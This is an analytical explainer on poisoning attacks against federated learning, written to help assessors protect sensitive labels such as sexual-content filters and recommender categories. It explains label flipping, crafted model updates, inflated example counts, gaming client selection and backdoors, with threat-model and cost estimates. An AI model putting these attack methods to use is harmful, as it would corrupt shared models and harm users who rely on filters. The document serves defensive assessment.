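# Poisoned client updates in federated learning: assessing the threat to sensitive labels in image and recommendation systems

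## How federated learning works and how a client can corrupt it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Each participant, such as a phone, a user account or a hospital, downloads the current model, trains it on its own records, and sends a server the resulting change to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output for a given input). The server combines the changes from many participants into a new model and sends it out for another round. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and proposed the method for mobile phones, whose photographs and typed messages are useful for training but too private to collect. Google has since used it in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in the recogniser for "Hey Siri", according to *Advances and Open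 Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

Researchers call each participant a client and the change it sends an update. Keeping clients' data private also leaves the system vulnerable, because the server's operator accepts updates from machines it does not control, computed on data it cannot see. In an attack called poisoning, a client sends a manipulated update that can make the shared model misclassify chosen images, treat one group of people worse than another, or recommend a chosen item. Poisoning matters most for labels where a mistake does serious harm, as when an image system on a social platform stops recognising sexual content.

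### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds, and Avent and colleagues break a typical round into five steps:

1. The server picks $n$ clients out of the $N$ that belong to the federation. Phones usually qualify only while they are idle, charging and on free wi-fi.
2. The server sends each of them the current parameters, $w_t$, and a training program.
3. Each client $k$ runs the program on its own data $D_k$ and ends with its own version of the parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$. Its update is the difference, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$.
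4. The clients return their updates and the server combines them by a formula known as the aggregation rule. It may leave out clients that are too slow.
5. The server applies the combined update to the model, and the next round begins.

According to the survey, a federation of phones usually trains for 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days, with 50 to 5,000 clients in each round.

Step 3 is ordinary training. The client feeds the model a small batch of examples, measures the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. McMahan and colleagues' contribution was to let each client take many such steps before reporting, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with taking one step per round. In one of their demonstrations, a model went through 600 images of digits 20 times in batches of 50, for a total of 240 steps. The server receives only the result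 of all those steps, not a record of how the client reached it.

The standard aggregation rule is federated averaging:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{|D_k|}{|D|}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of all the model's parameters at the start of round $t$, and $w_{t+1}$ is the list at the end. The sum runs over the $n$ selected clients. For each client $k$, $\Delta_k$ is its update and $|D_k|$ is its number of training examples, while $|D|$ is the total number of examples across all $n$ clients. The fractions add up to 1, so this is a weighted average in which a client with twice the data has twice the weight. Averaging the finished models $w_{t+1}^k$ instead of the updates gives the same result, because every client started from the same $w_t$. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2025) set out both forms in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*.

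Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks does not always produce a usable network. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit recognisers trained on different images. The average performed badly when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. This is why clients start each round from the parameters broadcast in step 2.

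In the version of federated learning that *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes, the client reports its own example count along with its update. Unless the server caps or checks that count, a client can overstate it to give its update more weight.

### Many devices or a few organisations

Federations come in two main kinds, which the literature calls cross-device and cross-silo. The typical figures below are from Avent and colleagues.

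| | Many devices (cross-device) | A few organisations (cross-silo) |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Phones and other consumer devices | Hospitals, banks, regional data centres |
| Number of clients | Up to 10 billion | 2 to 100 |
| Clients in each round | A small fraction | Most or all |
| Rounds in which one client takes part | Probably one at most | Potentially every round |
| Can the server address a particular client? | No | Yes |

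The boundary is loose. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) allows for hundreds of organisations, and other mixtures exist.

A single bad client can have far more influence in a small federation of hospitals than in a large population of phones. If 1,000 phones are picked from a population of 100 million in each of 1,000 rounds, a given phone has about a 1% chance of ever taking part. A hospital in a federation of ten equal partners contributes a tenth of the average in every round.

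On the other hand, the hospital's partners know who it is. They can monitor its updates over time and ask it questions, whereas a phone usually appears once and leaves no record for comparison. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that tampering with updates is unlikely to be a major risk among organisations, because contracts bind them and professionals maintain their software. That seems reasonable for banks, but the argument relies on the organisations' circumstances, and a hospital's contract does not stop an intruder who has entered its network from tampering with its updates.

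### Why an unusual update may be honest

Machines that share a training job in a data centre can draw their examples from one shuffled pool. Their updates are then similar, and a machine whose update is very different from the rest is probably broken. Federated clients have no common pool, as each holds what its owner photographed, typed or clicked on. McMahan and colleagues considered it a defining feature of the setting that no single user's data represents the population.

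Avent and colleagues classify the differences between clients' data by what varies. The inputs may vary while their meaning stays the same, as when people write the same words with a different slant. The mix of labels may vary by location, as with kangaroos, which are found mainly in Australia and in zoos. The same label may also look different from place to place. For example, parked cars are covered in snow in winter in some states but not in others. People may give the same input different labels because their judgments differ, and some clients hold far more data than others. Time of day also skews the data, because phones tend to train at night, so a round run at a given hour draws mostly on certain longitudes.

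Suppose a client's photographs come mainly from a breastfeeding support group and are all correctly labelled as non-sexual. Training on them pushes the model towards treating bare skin as harmless. An attacker who wants nudity to pass the filter would push it in much the same direction. The two lists of numbers the server receives may look alike, and it cannot inspect the photographs that would distinguish them because those never leave the phones.

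Throwing out every odd update can therefore harm honest users. Avent and colleagues warn that a federation can have a long tail of users whose honest updates a defence may discard as noise, and a model trained without those users will probably serve them worse. It is hard to say how often this would happen in practice, because most experiments simulate differences between clients by dividing a standard dataset by label, which reproduces only the uneven mix of labels. The survey lists measuring real differences between clients as an open problem.

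### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

An attacker who controls a client can interfere with its data or its update. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training examples but leaves the training program alone, so the program runs correctly and still produces a harmful update. The simplest form is label flipping, in which the attacker keeps the inputs and changes their labels. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a version that Fang and colleagues used against federated models. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, every 0 becomes a 9, every 1 becomes an 8, and so on, so a model trained on these labels learns systematic mistakes. An attacker with a narrower aim could relabel only the pictures marked "sexual content".

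In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself. This requires control of the client's software, which lets the attacker send any numbers, whether or not the client did any training.

Data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, because a model poisoner could directly send any update that false data could produce. A model poisoner can also send updates that no data could produce, as an example from Shejwalkar and colleagues shows. Suppose part of the model computes the larger of two values, $\max(x, y)$. Training relies on the gradient, which measures how much the output changes relative to a small change in an input. If $x$ is the larger value, the output changes exactly as $x$ does, so the gradient with respect to $x$ is 1. If $x$ is the smaller value, the output does not change, so the gradient is 0. No photograph, whatever its label, can make that gradient 50 or -50,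 but someone who writes the update by hand can use either value.

This shows that the model poisoner has more updates to choose from, but not how much more damage the extra ones do. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger, but knew of no formal result. They cite experiments by Bhagoji and colleagues which suggest that data poisoning is the weaker attack, especially when a client takes part in few rounds. However, mislabelling photographs is much easier than breaking into the training software on a phone, so an attacker may be able to recruit more clients for data poisoning. An assessor has to consider both the damage each client can do and the number of clients an attacker can recruit.

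Either method can be used for different kinds of attack. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy on inputs in general. A targeted attack causes errors on chosen inputs or classes without affecting the rest. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes the model err only when an input has a particular feature. One of the survey's examples is a model that labels green cars as birds and classifies everything else correctly. This would hardly change overall accuracy, which is the number most operators watch.

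### One parameter, ten clients

Under plain averaging, a single client can reverse the direction of an update. In a model with one parameter, for example, ten clients might hold equal amounts of data. Nine train honestly and return updates close to 1, but the tenth returns -50. The average is then about (9 - 50) / 10 = -4.1. With ten honest clients it would have been about 1, so the model moves in the wrong direction, and about four times as far.

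Suppose instead that the tenth client can only poison its data, and that the worst update its data can produce is -1. The average is then 0.8, so the model still improves, but a little more slowly.

Adding more clients reduces the effect of a given malicious update but does not limit how large that effect can be. Among 1,000 clients, a single -50 lowers the average only from 1 to about 0.95, but a single -5,099 would bring it back to -4.1. *ByzSecAgg* (2023), which proposes a more resistant protocol, notes that one malicious user can cause an arbitrarily large error in an average. Changing the weights does not help, because Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that no linear rule, meaning one that multiplies each update by a weight and adds the results, can tolerate even one such user.

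These are worst cases, and researchers dispute how far they apply to real systems. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that plain averaging resisted poisoning far better than the theory suggests when they assumed a realistically small share of malicious phones.

In 2016, McMahan and colleagues listed corrupted updates among the practical problems of federated learning but left them out of their study. A year later, Blanchard and colleagues considered both breakdowns and attacks in training spread over many worker machines, some of which might suffer a "Byzantine" failure, meaning they could output anything. Their paper replaced the average with Krum, a rule that keeps the one update closest to its neighbours. Other robust aggregation rules followed.

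Research on deliberately malicious clients developed in parallel, mostly between 2018 and 2020. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that clients could plant backdoors through their updates, Bhagoji and colleagues did so with anomaly detectors running on the server, and Fang and colleagues reported that several of the robust rules did little to stop attacks designed against them. One reason is that the guarantees behind such rules rest on assumptions about the learning problem that often fail when clients have very different data. Theory also still lags behind practice. MultiKrum, a popular extension of Krum, had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) supplied one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

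### What secure aggregation hides

So far the server could read the ten updates and notice the -50. Many designs deliberately prevent this, because an update can reveal the data behind it. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a keyboard model, which commonly has, for each word in its vocabulary, at least one parameter that changes only if the user has typed that word. Anyone who reads the update can therefore tell which words the user typed. However, the server needs only the sum of the updates to compute their average.

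Secure aggregation uses cryptography to give the server only the sum of the clients' updates. In the basic form of Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol, every pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients hold 1 and -50 and agree on 700, they send 701 and -750. The server can't work out either client's true value from these numbers, but they add up to -49, as the true values do. The full protocol masks every parameter this way and uses modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, so that a masked value looks completely random. Further steps let the server remove the masks left uncancelled when clients drop out, provided no more than a third do.

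In the ten-client example, the server now receives only the total, -41, and the number of clients. Ten clients that each sent -4.1 would produce the same total, so the server cannot find the outlier or directly apply a rule such as the median, which needs the separate values. Secure aggregation protects the clients' privacy but does not stop the bad update from entering the sum, so the model's integrity needs some other protection. Bonawitz and colleagues analysed three kinds of threat, and in all three the users follow the protocol while the server tries to learn more than it should.

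An assessor must find out whether a given system has secure aggregation or a robust aggregation rule. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tabulates 14 federated learning platforms from industry and universities. All 14 offer federated averaging, seven offer secure aggregation, and only three list a robust aggregation rule.

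## Deciding which labels are sensitive and how to measure harm to them

A poisoned model can be almost as accurate overall as an unpoisoned one and still fail on the few labels that matter most. An assessor therefore needs a list of those labels before testing, and a separate measure for each way the model can fail on them.

### Sensitive labels and sensitive attributes

A label is what the model assigns to an input, such as "sexual content" for a photograph. It is sensitive if omitting it or assigning it wrongly does serious harm. A sensitive attribute, by contrast, is a characteristic of a person, such as sex, race or age, whether or not the model receives it.

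Meerza and Liu (2024), in *EAB-FL*, distinguish the label from the group by writing each training example as $(x, y, g)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ the label and $g$ the group. For a photograph of a woman at the beach, $x$ is the picture, $y$ is "not sexual" and $g$ is "female". In a video recommender, $x$ might be a user's viewing history and a particular video, $y$ whether the user is interested in that video, and $g$ the user's age group.

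Other authors use the term "sensitive label" differently. *RESFL* (2025) uses it for attributes such as race and gender. In research on label privacy, it means a label that must stay secret. *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* (2022) gives an example in which the inputs are public but the label reveals a user's interests. Getting such a label wrong may do little damage. *Attacks on fairness in Federated Learning* (2023) reports an attack that made a model "unfair" by favouring two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. This is evidence that an attacker can make a model favour some labels over others, but it involves no group of people.

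Some image labels name an attribute of a person, such as "woman". Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, object to such tags because appearance does not settle a person's gender, and tagging takes away the person's chance to state it themselves. A tag can also be harmless on most pictures but degrading on others, as "gorilla" was when Google Photos applied it to Black people. A list of sensitive labels therefore has to include pairings of labels and pictures as well as single labels. Katzman and colleagues think it is probably impossible to identify every bad pairing in advance, so an operator should expect to add to the list as complaints come in.

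### Three kinds of harm

For each label, an assessor can ask what happens if the model misses it, if the model applies it wrongly, and if either error falls more on one group. These are some possible answers:

| Label | Missed | Wrongly applied | Errors fall more on one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sexual content" on a photograph | Children see explicit images | A user loses a harmless photograph | Women lose beach photographs that men can keep |
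| "Suitable for children" on a video | Children have fewer videos to watch | Children see violent videos | Children who speak a minority language see more violent videos |
| "Interested in gambling" for a user | A gambler sees fewer betting adverts | A user who avoids gambling sees betting adverts | Young men see most of the wrongly placed adverts |

Which error is most dangerous depends on the label. A filter for sexual content does the most damage when it misses sexual content, but a "suitable for children" label is most dangerous when the model applies it to unsuitable content.

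The people harmed may not be the clients. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, reviewed 121 papers and found that many define fairness between clients without saying whom it protects. In a federation of hospitals, the clients are the hospitals, but a wrong diagnosis harms the patients. An attack can also damage a group's standing without reducing any one person's opportunities. Katzman and colleagues give the example of systems that tag female doctors as "nurse". Few people would list "nurse" as a sensitive label, and the harm depends entirely on whose pictures receive it.

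Security researchers describe attacks by the attacker's goal, and Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of violation. An integrity violation gets something past the system without disrupting the rest of the service, as when a filter misses one person's explicit uploads. An availability violation makes the service fail its legitimate users, as when the filter blocks their harmless photographs. A targeted attack can cause either, because "targeted" refers only to the attacker's choice of inputs. Shejwalkar and colleagues class untargeted attacks as availability violations because they degrade the whole service, possibly including its accuracy on sensitive labels. An attacker may want a specific wrong label or accept any wrong label. For example, an attacker who wants to get an explicit picture past a filter can use any label except "sexual content".

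### Measures for labels and for groups

For a single label, every test input is counted in one of four groups. True positives ($TP$) should get the label and do, while false negatives ($FN$) should get it but do not. False positives ($FP$) get the label incorrectly, and true negatives ($TN$) correctly do not get it.

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad\qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

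Recall falls when the model misses the label more often, and the false positive rate rises when the model applies it wrongly more often. For a targeted attack or a backdoor, an assessor also needs the attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{chosen inputs that get the output the attacker wants}}{\text{all inputs the attacker chose}}$$

For a backdoor, the chosen inputs are those with the feature that activates it. A model trained without the attacker also makes mistakes, so the error rate on the chosen inputs means little unless it is compared with that model's rate.

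To compare two groups, numbered 0 and 1, let $\hat{Y}=1$ mean that the model applies the label and $Y=1$ that the input deserves it, and let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be probabilities within each group. Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, set out the usual measures:

$$\text{demographic parity gap} = |P_0(\hat{Y}=1) - P_1(\hat{Y}=1)|$$

$$\text{equal opportunity gap} = |P_0(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1) - P_1(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1)|$$

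The equal opportunity gap is the difference in recall between the groups. Replacing $Y=1$ with $Y=0$ gives the difference in false positive rates. A model with neither difference satisfies equalized odds.

The demographic parity gap ignores whether the label is right. If one group posts more explicit images than another, even a perfect filter has a gap, so for moderation a change in the gap is more informative than its size. The gap is more useful for a recommender, because nobody knows whether a user would have liked a video the system never offered, but an assessor can still compare how often each group sees an item.

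The equal opportunity gap has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't measure false positives. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced it for decisions where a positive result is an advantage, such as a loan. People who would repay must have an equal chance of getting the loan, but the condition doesn't cover those who would default. On a moderation label, a positive result is a penalty, so the condition leaves out people with harmless photographs, who most need protection from that penalty. An assessor should therefore always report the false positive gap as well.

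### How accuracy hides the harm

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, of which 100 are sexual. A model trained without poisoned updates correctly flags 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 harmless images, which is 198. Together with the 10 sexual images it misses, that makes 208 errors, so its accuracy is 97.92%.

If poisoning cuts recall from 90% to 40%, the model misses 60 sexual images instead of 10, but those 50 extra errors lower accuracy by only 0.5 points. A model that never applied the label would have 99% accuracy, which is higher than the unpoisoned model's.

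In another attack, recall stays at 90%, but the false positive rate rises from 2% to 12% among 500 harmless photographs of one group. The model flags 60 of them instead of 10, which again adds 50 errors and lowers overall accuracy by 0.5 percentage points.

| | Honest model | Recall attacked | One group attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.92% | 97.42% | 97.42% |
| Recall | 90% | 40% | 90% |
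| False positive rate, all harmless images | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| False positive rate, the group's 500 images | 2% | 2% | 12% |

When the attack targets one group, even the false positive rate for the whole label barely changes, because it also includes the other 9,400 harmless images. The equal opportunity gap does not change at all, because it counts only sexual images. The numbers in this example are invented, but Kasyap and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used a single malicious client to widen the gaps between groups while accuracy stayed about the same.

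An operator could easily overlook a half-point fall in overall accuracy because, as Shejwalkar and colleagues point out, a provider has no reliable benchmark for the accuracy its model would have reached without an attack. In their reassuring results for plain averaging, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.6% to 85.1% when 0.1% of clients poisoned their data. This loss from an untargeted attack is small, but it is three times the loss in the example, and it does not rule out a much larger loss on one label.

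Rare labels also need more test images than a natural sample provides. With 100 sexual images, a model whose true recall is 90% will usually score between 84% and 96% by chance. A test that size would detect a fall to 40% but could easily miss a fall to 85%. The assessor can add sexual images without distorting either rate, because recall is calculated only from images that should have the label and the false positive rate only from those that should not. Adding them would change overall accuracy, which is another reason not to rely on it.

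### When the server does not know the groups

The false positive rate, recall and the attack success rate require only a test set with correct labels. The group measures also require knowing who is in each photograph, or who posted it. Taik and colleagues note that federated servers typically lack that information. *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure* (Juarez and Korolova, 2022) explains that data on group membership is hard to obtain because European data protection law requires explicit consent and privacy safeguards for collecting it, and because members of stigmatised groups may give false answers if they do not trust the safeguards.

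One common substitute for comparing groups is to compare clients, measuring either how much accuracy varies between them or how poorly the model performs for the worst-served client. This requires no data on personal attributes, but a hospital's average can hide poor results for its female patients, and the people in a phone's photos are often not its owner.

A better option for images is to control the test pictures. Katzman and colleagues describe tests that change one feature and check whether the tags change, for example by retaking a photograph with a wig or pairing similar pictures of male and female chief executives. The assessor needs group information only for people who agreed to appear in the test, and no client has to reveal anything. However, the test pictures may not resemble what users post.

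Researchers have also tried to estimate group membership when labels are missing. RESFL's variants without group labels use stand-ins such as the type of camera, the time of day or how uncertain the model is, and recovered over 90% of the improvement in fairness and privacy that the method achieved with group labels. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (2023) trains a classifier on the few records that include the attribute, in one test 3% of a dataset of 48,842 people, and uses it to guess the attribute for the rest. The guesses are useful only if the other data predict the attribute. Both methods address unfairness that arises by accident. An attacker may pick a group that the stand-ins do not track, so a small estimated gap is weak evidence that no attack has occurred.

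Clients that know their users' groups could also compute the gap themselves, but local gaps do not add up to the overall one. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026) note in *Fairis* that every client can report a gap of zero while the gap in the pooled data is close to 1.

For example, suppose two hospitals use the same model to detect a disease. One has 99 sick men and 1 sick woman, and the model finds them all. The other has 1 sick man and 99 sick women, but its scanner produces different images and the model misses all 100 patients. Within each hospital, the model's recall is the same for men and women, so both report a gap of zero. Across both hospitals, the model finds 99 of 100 men and 1 of 100 women, a gap of 98 points.

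The hospitals can avoid this by reporting counts instead of gaps. *FedFACT* (2025) uses confusion matrices, which are tables of the four counts above. Adding up these counts for each group across clients gives the correct overall rates. But a malicious client can falsify its counts as easily as its update. Trivedi and colleagues' defence gives less weight to clients that report a larger gap, and they concede that a client can defeat it by lying. Authentication does not help, because it proves who sent a score, not that the client computed it correctly. Client reports can reveal accidental unfairness, but a test for poisoning needs data that the attacker does not control.

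### What group data costs in privacy

*PrivFairFL* (2022) warns that information about individuals can leak when clients send fairness measures or attribute values, and even from the totals the server computes. Its remedy is to hide each client's contribution with cryptography and to add random noise (differential privacy) so that the result reveals little about any one person.

Juarez and Korolova's method adds the noise on each phone, so users need not trust the server. It measures the difference between two groups' average performance, $|m_A - m_B|$, where each client tests the model on its own data. The client reports its true group with a set probability and otherwise reports the other group. If it reports the other group, it replaces its performance score with zero before adding noise, so that its real score does not count towards the wrong group. The server can use the known probabilities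 to correct for the false reports on average, but it cannot determine any one client's group with certainty.

This method works only with very many clients. If each reports its true group about 87% of the time, 10 million clients are enough to keep the error below one percentage point with 99% probability. With 100,000 clients and the same settings, that bound rises to ten points, which is as large as the gap in the example above. Errors in the paper's simulation were much smaller than these bounds. Still, the error grows quickly for groups that make up less than 1% of clients, and a federation of ten hospitals is too small to use the method.

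Training with differential privacy can itself harm small groups. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Granqvist and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing fairness in private federated learning*, found that it made models less fair, because the added noise makes patterns in under-represented groups hard to learn. If a system uses differential privacy, an assessor should compare the poisoned model with one trained under the same noise but without an attacker. Otherwise the assessor may blame the attacker for a gap that differential privacy caused.

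## Deciding how strong an attacker to assume

The damage an assessor finds depends on the attacker the test simulates. One malicious phone in 10,000 may have no measurable effect on a model that one in five would ruin. An assessor therefore begins with a threat model, a written statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

The attacker's goal determines what to measure. If the attacker wants explicit pictures to pass a filter, the assessor measures the filter's recall on those pictures. If a rival company wants to make the whole service work a little worse, overall accuracy is a fair measure of its success.

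Assumptions about an attacker's knowledge cover the model and other clients' data. Some attackers never see the model in training, while others see its parameters whenever the server picks one of their clients. The first group learns little from using the app because, as Shejwalkar and colleagues point out, a phone in a production system runs one model and trains another. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that an attacker can read only the data on the clients it controls. Some published attacks also need the honest clients' updates from the same round. Chen and colleagues consider this impractical, partly because an attacker who waited for the slowest honest client could miss the deadline for sending its own update.

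An attacker's capability includes the share of clients it controls, whether it can change their updates or only their data, and whether it acts once or repeatedly. The share is usually larger for data poisoning because it requires less access to each phone.

An attacker can poison data or model updates, see the model or not, and act once or repeatedly, which makes eight combinations. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that only two are realistic: one-off data poisoning by an attacker who cannot see the model, and repeated model poisoning by one who can. Anyone who can rewrite an update has already broken into a client and can see the model there, so model poisoning without seeing the model is unrealistic. An attacker with that much access also has no reason to use only false data or to attack only once. An attacker who cannot see the model has no new information to adapt to, and so gains nothing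 by repeatedly changing the false data.

The argument against repeated data poisoning is the weakest of these, because it holds only within one training run. If a platform retrains its filter every month, users can see which pictures the latest version lets through and change their labels before the next retraining.

### How many clients an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the settings in earlier papers on untargeted attacks with those they considered realistic for a federation of phones:

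| | Earlier papers | Realistic for phones |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in the federation | 50 to 100 | 1,000 to 10 billion |
| Clients in each round | All | A small fraction |
| Malicious clients, data poisoning | 20% to 50% | Up to 0.1% |
| Malicious clients, model poisoning | 20% to 50% | Up to 0.01% |
| False examples per malicious client | About as many as an honest client has | Up to 100 times as many |

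Shejwalkar and colleagues assume low percentages of compromised clients mainly because of cost. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of its clients would mean controlling 250 million phones. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and remove their protections, rent phones that someone else has already infected, or plant malicious code in a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid antivirus software and Android's own checks, and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training program. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that anyone with that much access could make money more directly by stealing passwords, faking clicks on adverts or demanding ransoms. An insider might control a double-digit share of clients, but would probably control the server too, in which case robust aggregation would not help.

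At $25 each, 250 million phones would cost $6.25 billion. The 0.01% limit would still allow 100,000 phones, at a cost of $2.5 million. A government or a large criminal group could afford $2.5 million, and an attacker who wants abusive images to pass a filter may not care that fraud is more profitable.

The limits are also expert judgements. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, based them on surveys and discussions among specialists, not on a count of hacked phones. A fixed percentage is a poor guide for small federations because attackers pay for each phone. For $2,500, an attacker could buy 100 phones, which is 0.01% of a million clients but 1% of 10,000.

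A small share of clients can also have a large share of the total weight. Suppose 1,000 of a million clients are malicious and each trains on 100 times as many examples as an honest client. If the server weights updates by number of examples, as federated averaging does, the malicious 0.1% of clients have about 9% of the total weight. Capping the number of examples the server counts for each client removes this advantage.

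### What untargeted attacks achieved at those shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested their limits on three datasets. FEMNIST consists of handwritten letters and digits, which they divided among 34,000 simulated clients. They divided the CIFAR10 pictures among 1,000 clients and Purchase, a set of shopping records, among 5,000. The server picked 50 clients per round for FEMNIST and 25 for the others, and combined their updates by plain averaging. These are the headline accuracies:

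| | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Earlier papers had claimed that a single malicious client could stop a model trained by plain averaging from learning at all. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that such models are "highly robust" in practice, because the server picks so few clients for each round that many rounds include no malicious one. When they added a simple defence such as norm bounding, which caps the size of each update, accuracy fell by at most one percentage point at these shares of malicious clients.

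The results for plain averaging are less reliable than they appear in the table. For FEMNIST, the loss from data poisoning is about 5 points in the detailed results but 2 in the headline figures, and the loss from model poisoning is 2 points in the detailed results but 10 in the headline figures. A 0.01% share of clients is also impossible in two of the tests, since it would be a tenth of a client for CIFAR10 and half a client for Purchase.

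The reported accuracy is a bigger problem because it is the highest the model reached in any round. With plain averaging, one huge update from a model poisoner can ruin the model, but the reported accuracy still comes from the best round before that happened. On FEMNIST, 0.01% is about three clients, and the chance that the server picks at least one of them during 500 rounds is 89%. An operator would get the accuracy in the table only by noticing the damage and restoring an earlier version of the model.

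The tests were harsher than the limits in one respect. Each data poisoner trained on 20,000 to 50,000 false examples, while an average honest client had only about 20 examples on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR10. When each poisoner used no more than 100 times the average, the loss on these two datasets was negligible even with 1% of clients malicious.

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated federations of organisations, such as banks and hospitals, in which some customers or patients supply false data. Under plain averaging, the effect on accuracy was negligible whether these malicious people were spread across the organisations or concentrated in a few. They did not test the case where an intruder controls an organisation's own training system, because they considered it unlikely.

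All of these attacks were untargeted, and a large loss of accuracy on one label may barely change overall accuracy, so the results are weak evidence about sensitive labels. Other work surveyed by Shejwalkar and colleagues suggests that targeted attacks are easier. They describe an experiment by Bhagoji and colleagues in which one malicious client made a model trained by plain averaging misclassify a single chosen input with 100% success. They also note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor in a defended system but has no effect as an untargeted attack, even on an undefended one.

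### How often the server picks a malicious client

If the server picks $n$ of $N$ clients at random and $m$ of the $N$ are malicious, the chance that a round includes at least one malicious client is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-m}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^m$$

The fraction with the two binomial coefficients is the chance that all $n$ clients are honest. The approximation on the right is close when $N$ is large. With a million clients, 1,000 picked per round and 100 malicious, each malicious client has a 99.9% chance of being left out, and the chance that all 100 are left out is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90.5%. About 9.5% of rounds therefore include at least one malicious client.

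Chen and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that many published attacks could not happen in practice, because they need malicious clients in several consecutive rounds. They estimate that if the server picks a tenth of the clients each round, the chance of an attack in five consecutive rounds is $0.1^5$, or 0.001%.

That figure is correct for one given client. But an attacker with several clients does not need the server to pick the same one five times, since any of them can continue the attack. With 10 malicious clients among 100 and 10 picked per round, 67% of rounds include at least one, and the chance that five given rounds all include one is $0.67^5$, or about 13%. Over 500 rounds, five such rounds in a row are almost certain.

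| Clients | Malicious | Picked per round | Rounds with at least one malicious client | Five given rounds in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 (0.01%) | 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.0008% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 100 | 1 (1%) | 10 | 10% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 10 (10%) | 10 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 1 (10%) | 10 | 100% | 100% |

Chen and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for 100 hacked phones in a million, but not for a small federation with several malicious clients. Some papers assume a fixed number of malicious clients in every round, which can require an attacker to control far more clients than readers would guess. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need to control 71 of 100 clients to have a 99% chance of at least four in a round of ten. The exact number is 69, because the server cannot pick the same client twice in a round.

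Infrequent selection protects a model only if each update has limited influence. If the server averages updates without capping their size, one huge update can do the damage, and the attacker can wait until one of its clients is selected. The formula also assumes that every client is equally likely to be picked. An attacker can keep its machines idle and charging all day so that they qualify for more rounds than ordinary phones, and the server may then pick them more often than their share of all clients would imply. An operator can check for this in its selection records.

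### Backdoors with random selection and uneven clients

Chen and colleagues simulated backdoor attacks with 100 clients, of which between 1 and 10 were malicious. The server picked 10 clients at random each round and used plain averaging with no added defence. The experiments had an idealised version, in which clients were alike and reliable, and a realistic one, in which clients had different mixes of labels and different computing speeds, and some lost their connection before they could report.

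They chose plain averaging because it is the usual rule on the 14 platforms they surveyed. Eight of the 14 can run real systems, and the other six only simulate them. Of those eight, only IBM's and Alibaba's platforms list a robust aggregation rule. However, the survey covers what the software offers, and a company may have added its own defences.

Chen and colleagues also used the survey to rule out attacks that enlarge the malicious update. More than half of the industrial platforms do not offer secure aggregation, so their operators could see an oversized update. Enlarging updates also damaged accuracy on ordinary inputs. But operators who can see the size of updates may not check it, so an assessor should leave this attack out only if the server checks or limits update size.

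Most papers on backdoors report the attack success rate after the last round. Chen and colleagues instead average it over the last tenth of the rounds and measure how much it varies:

$$\text{average success} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} s_t \qquad\qquad \text{variation} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R}\left(s_t - \text{average success}\right)^2}$$

Here $R$ is the set of rounds in the last tenth of training, $|R|$ is the number of those rounds and $s_t$ is the attack success rate after round $t$. Suppose a backdoor works on 95% of the chosen inputs after every odd round and on 5% after every even one. A paper could report either figure, depending on when training stops. The average is 50% and the variation is 45 points. Chen and colleagues report the same two statistics for accuracy on ordinary inputs, because an attack that visibly damages the model is easier to notice.

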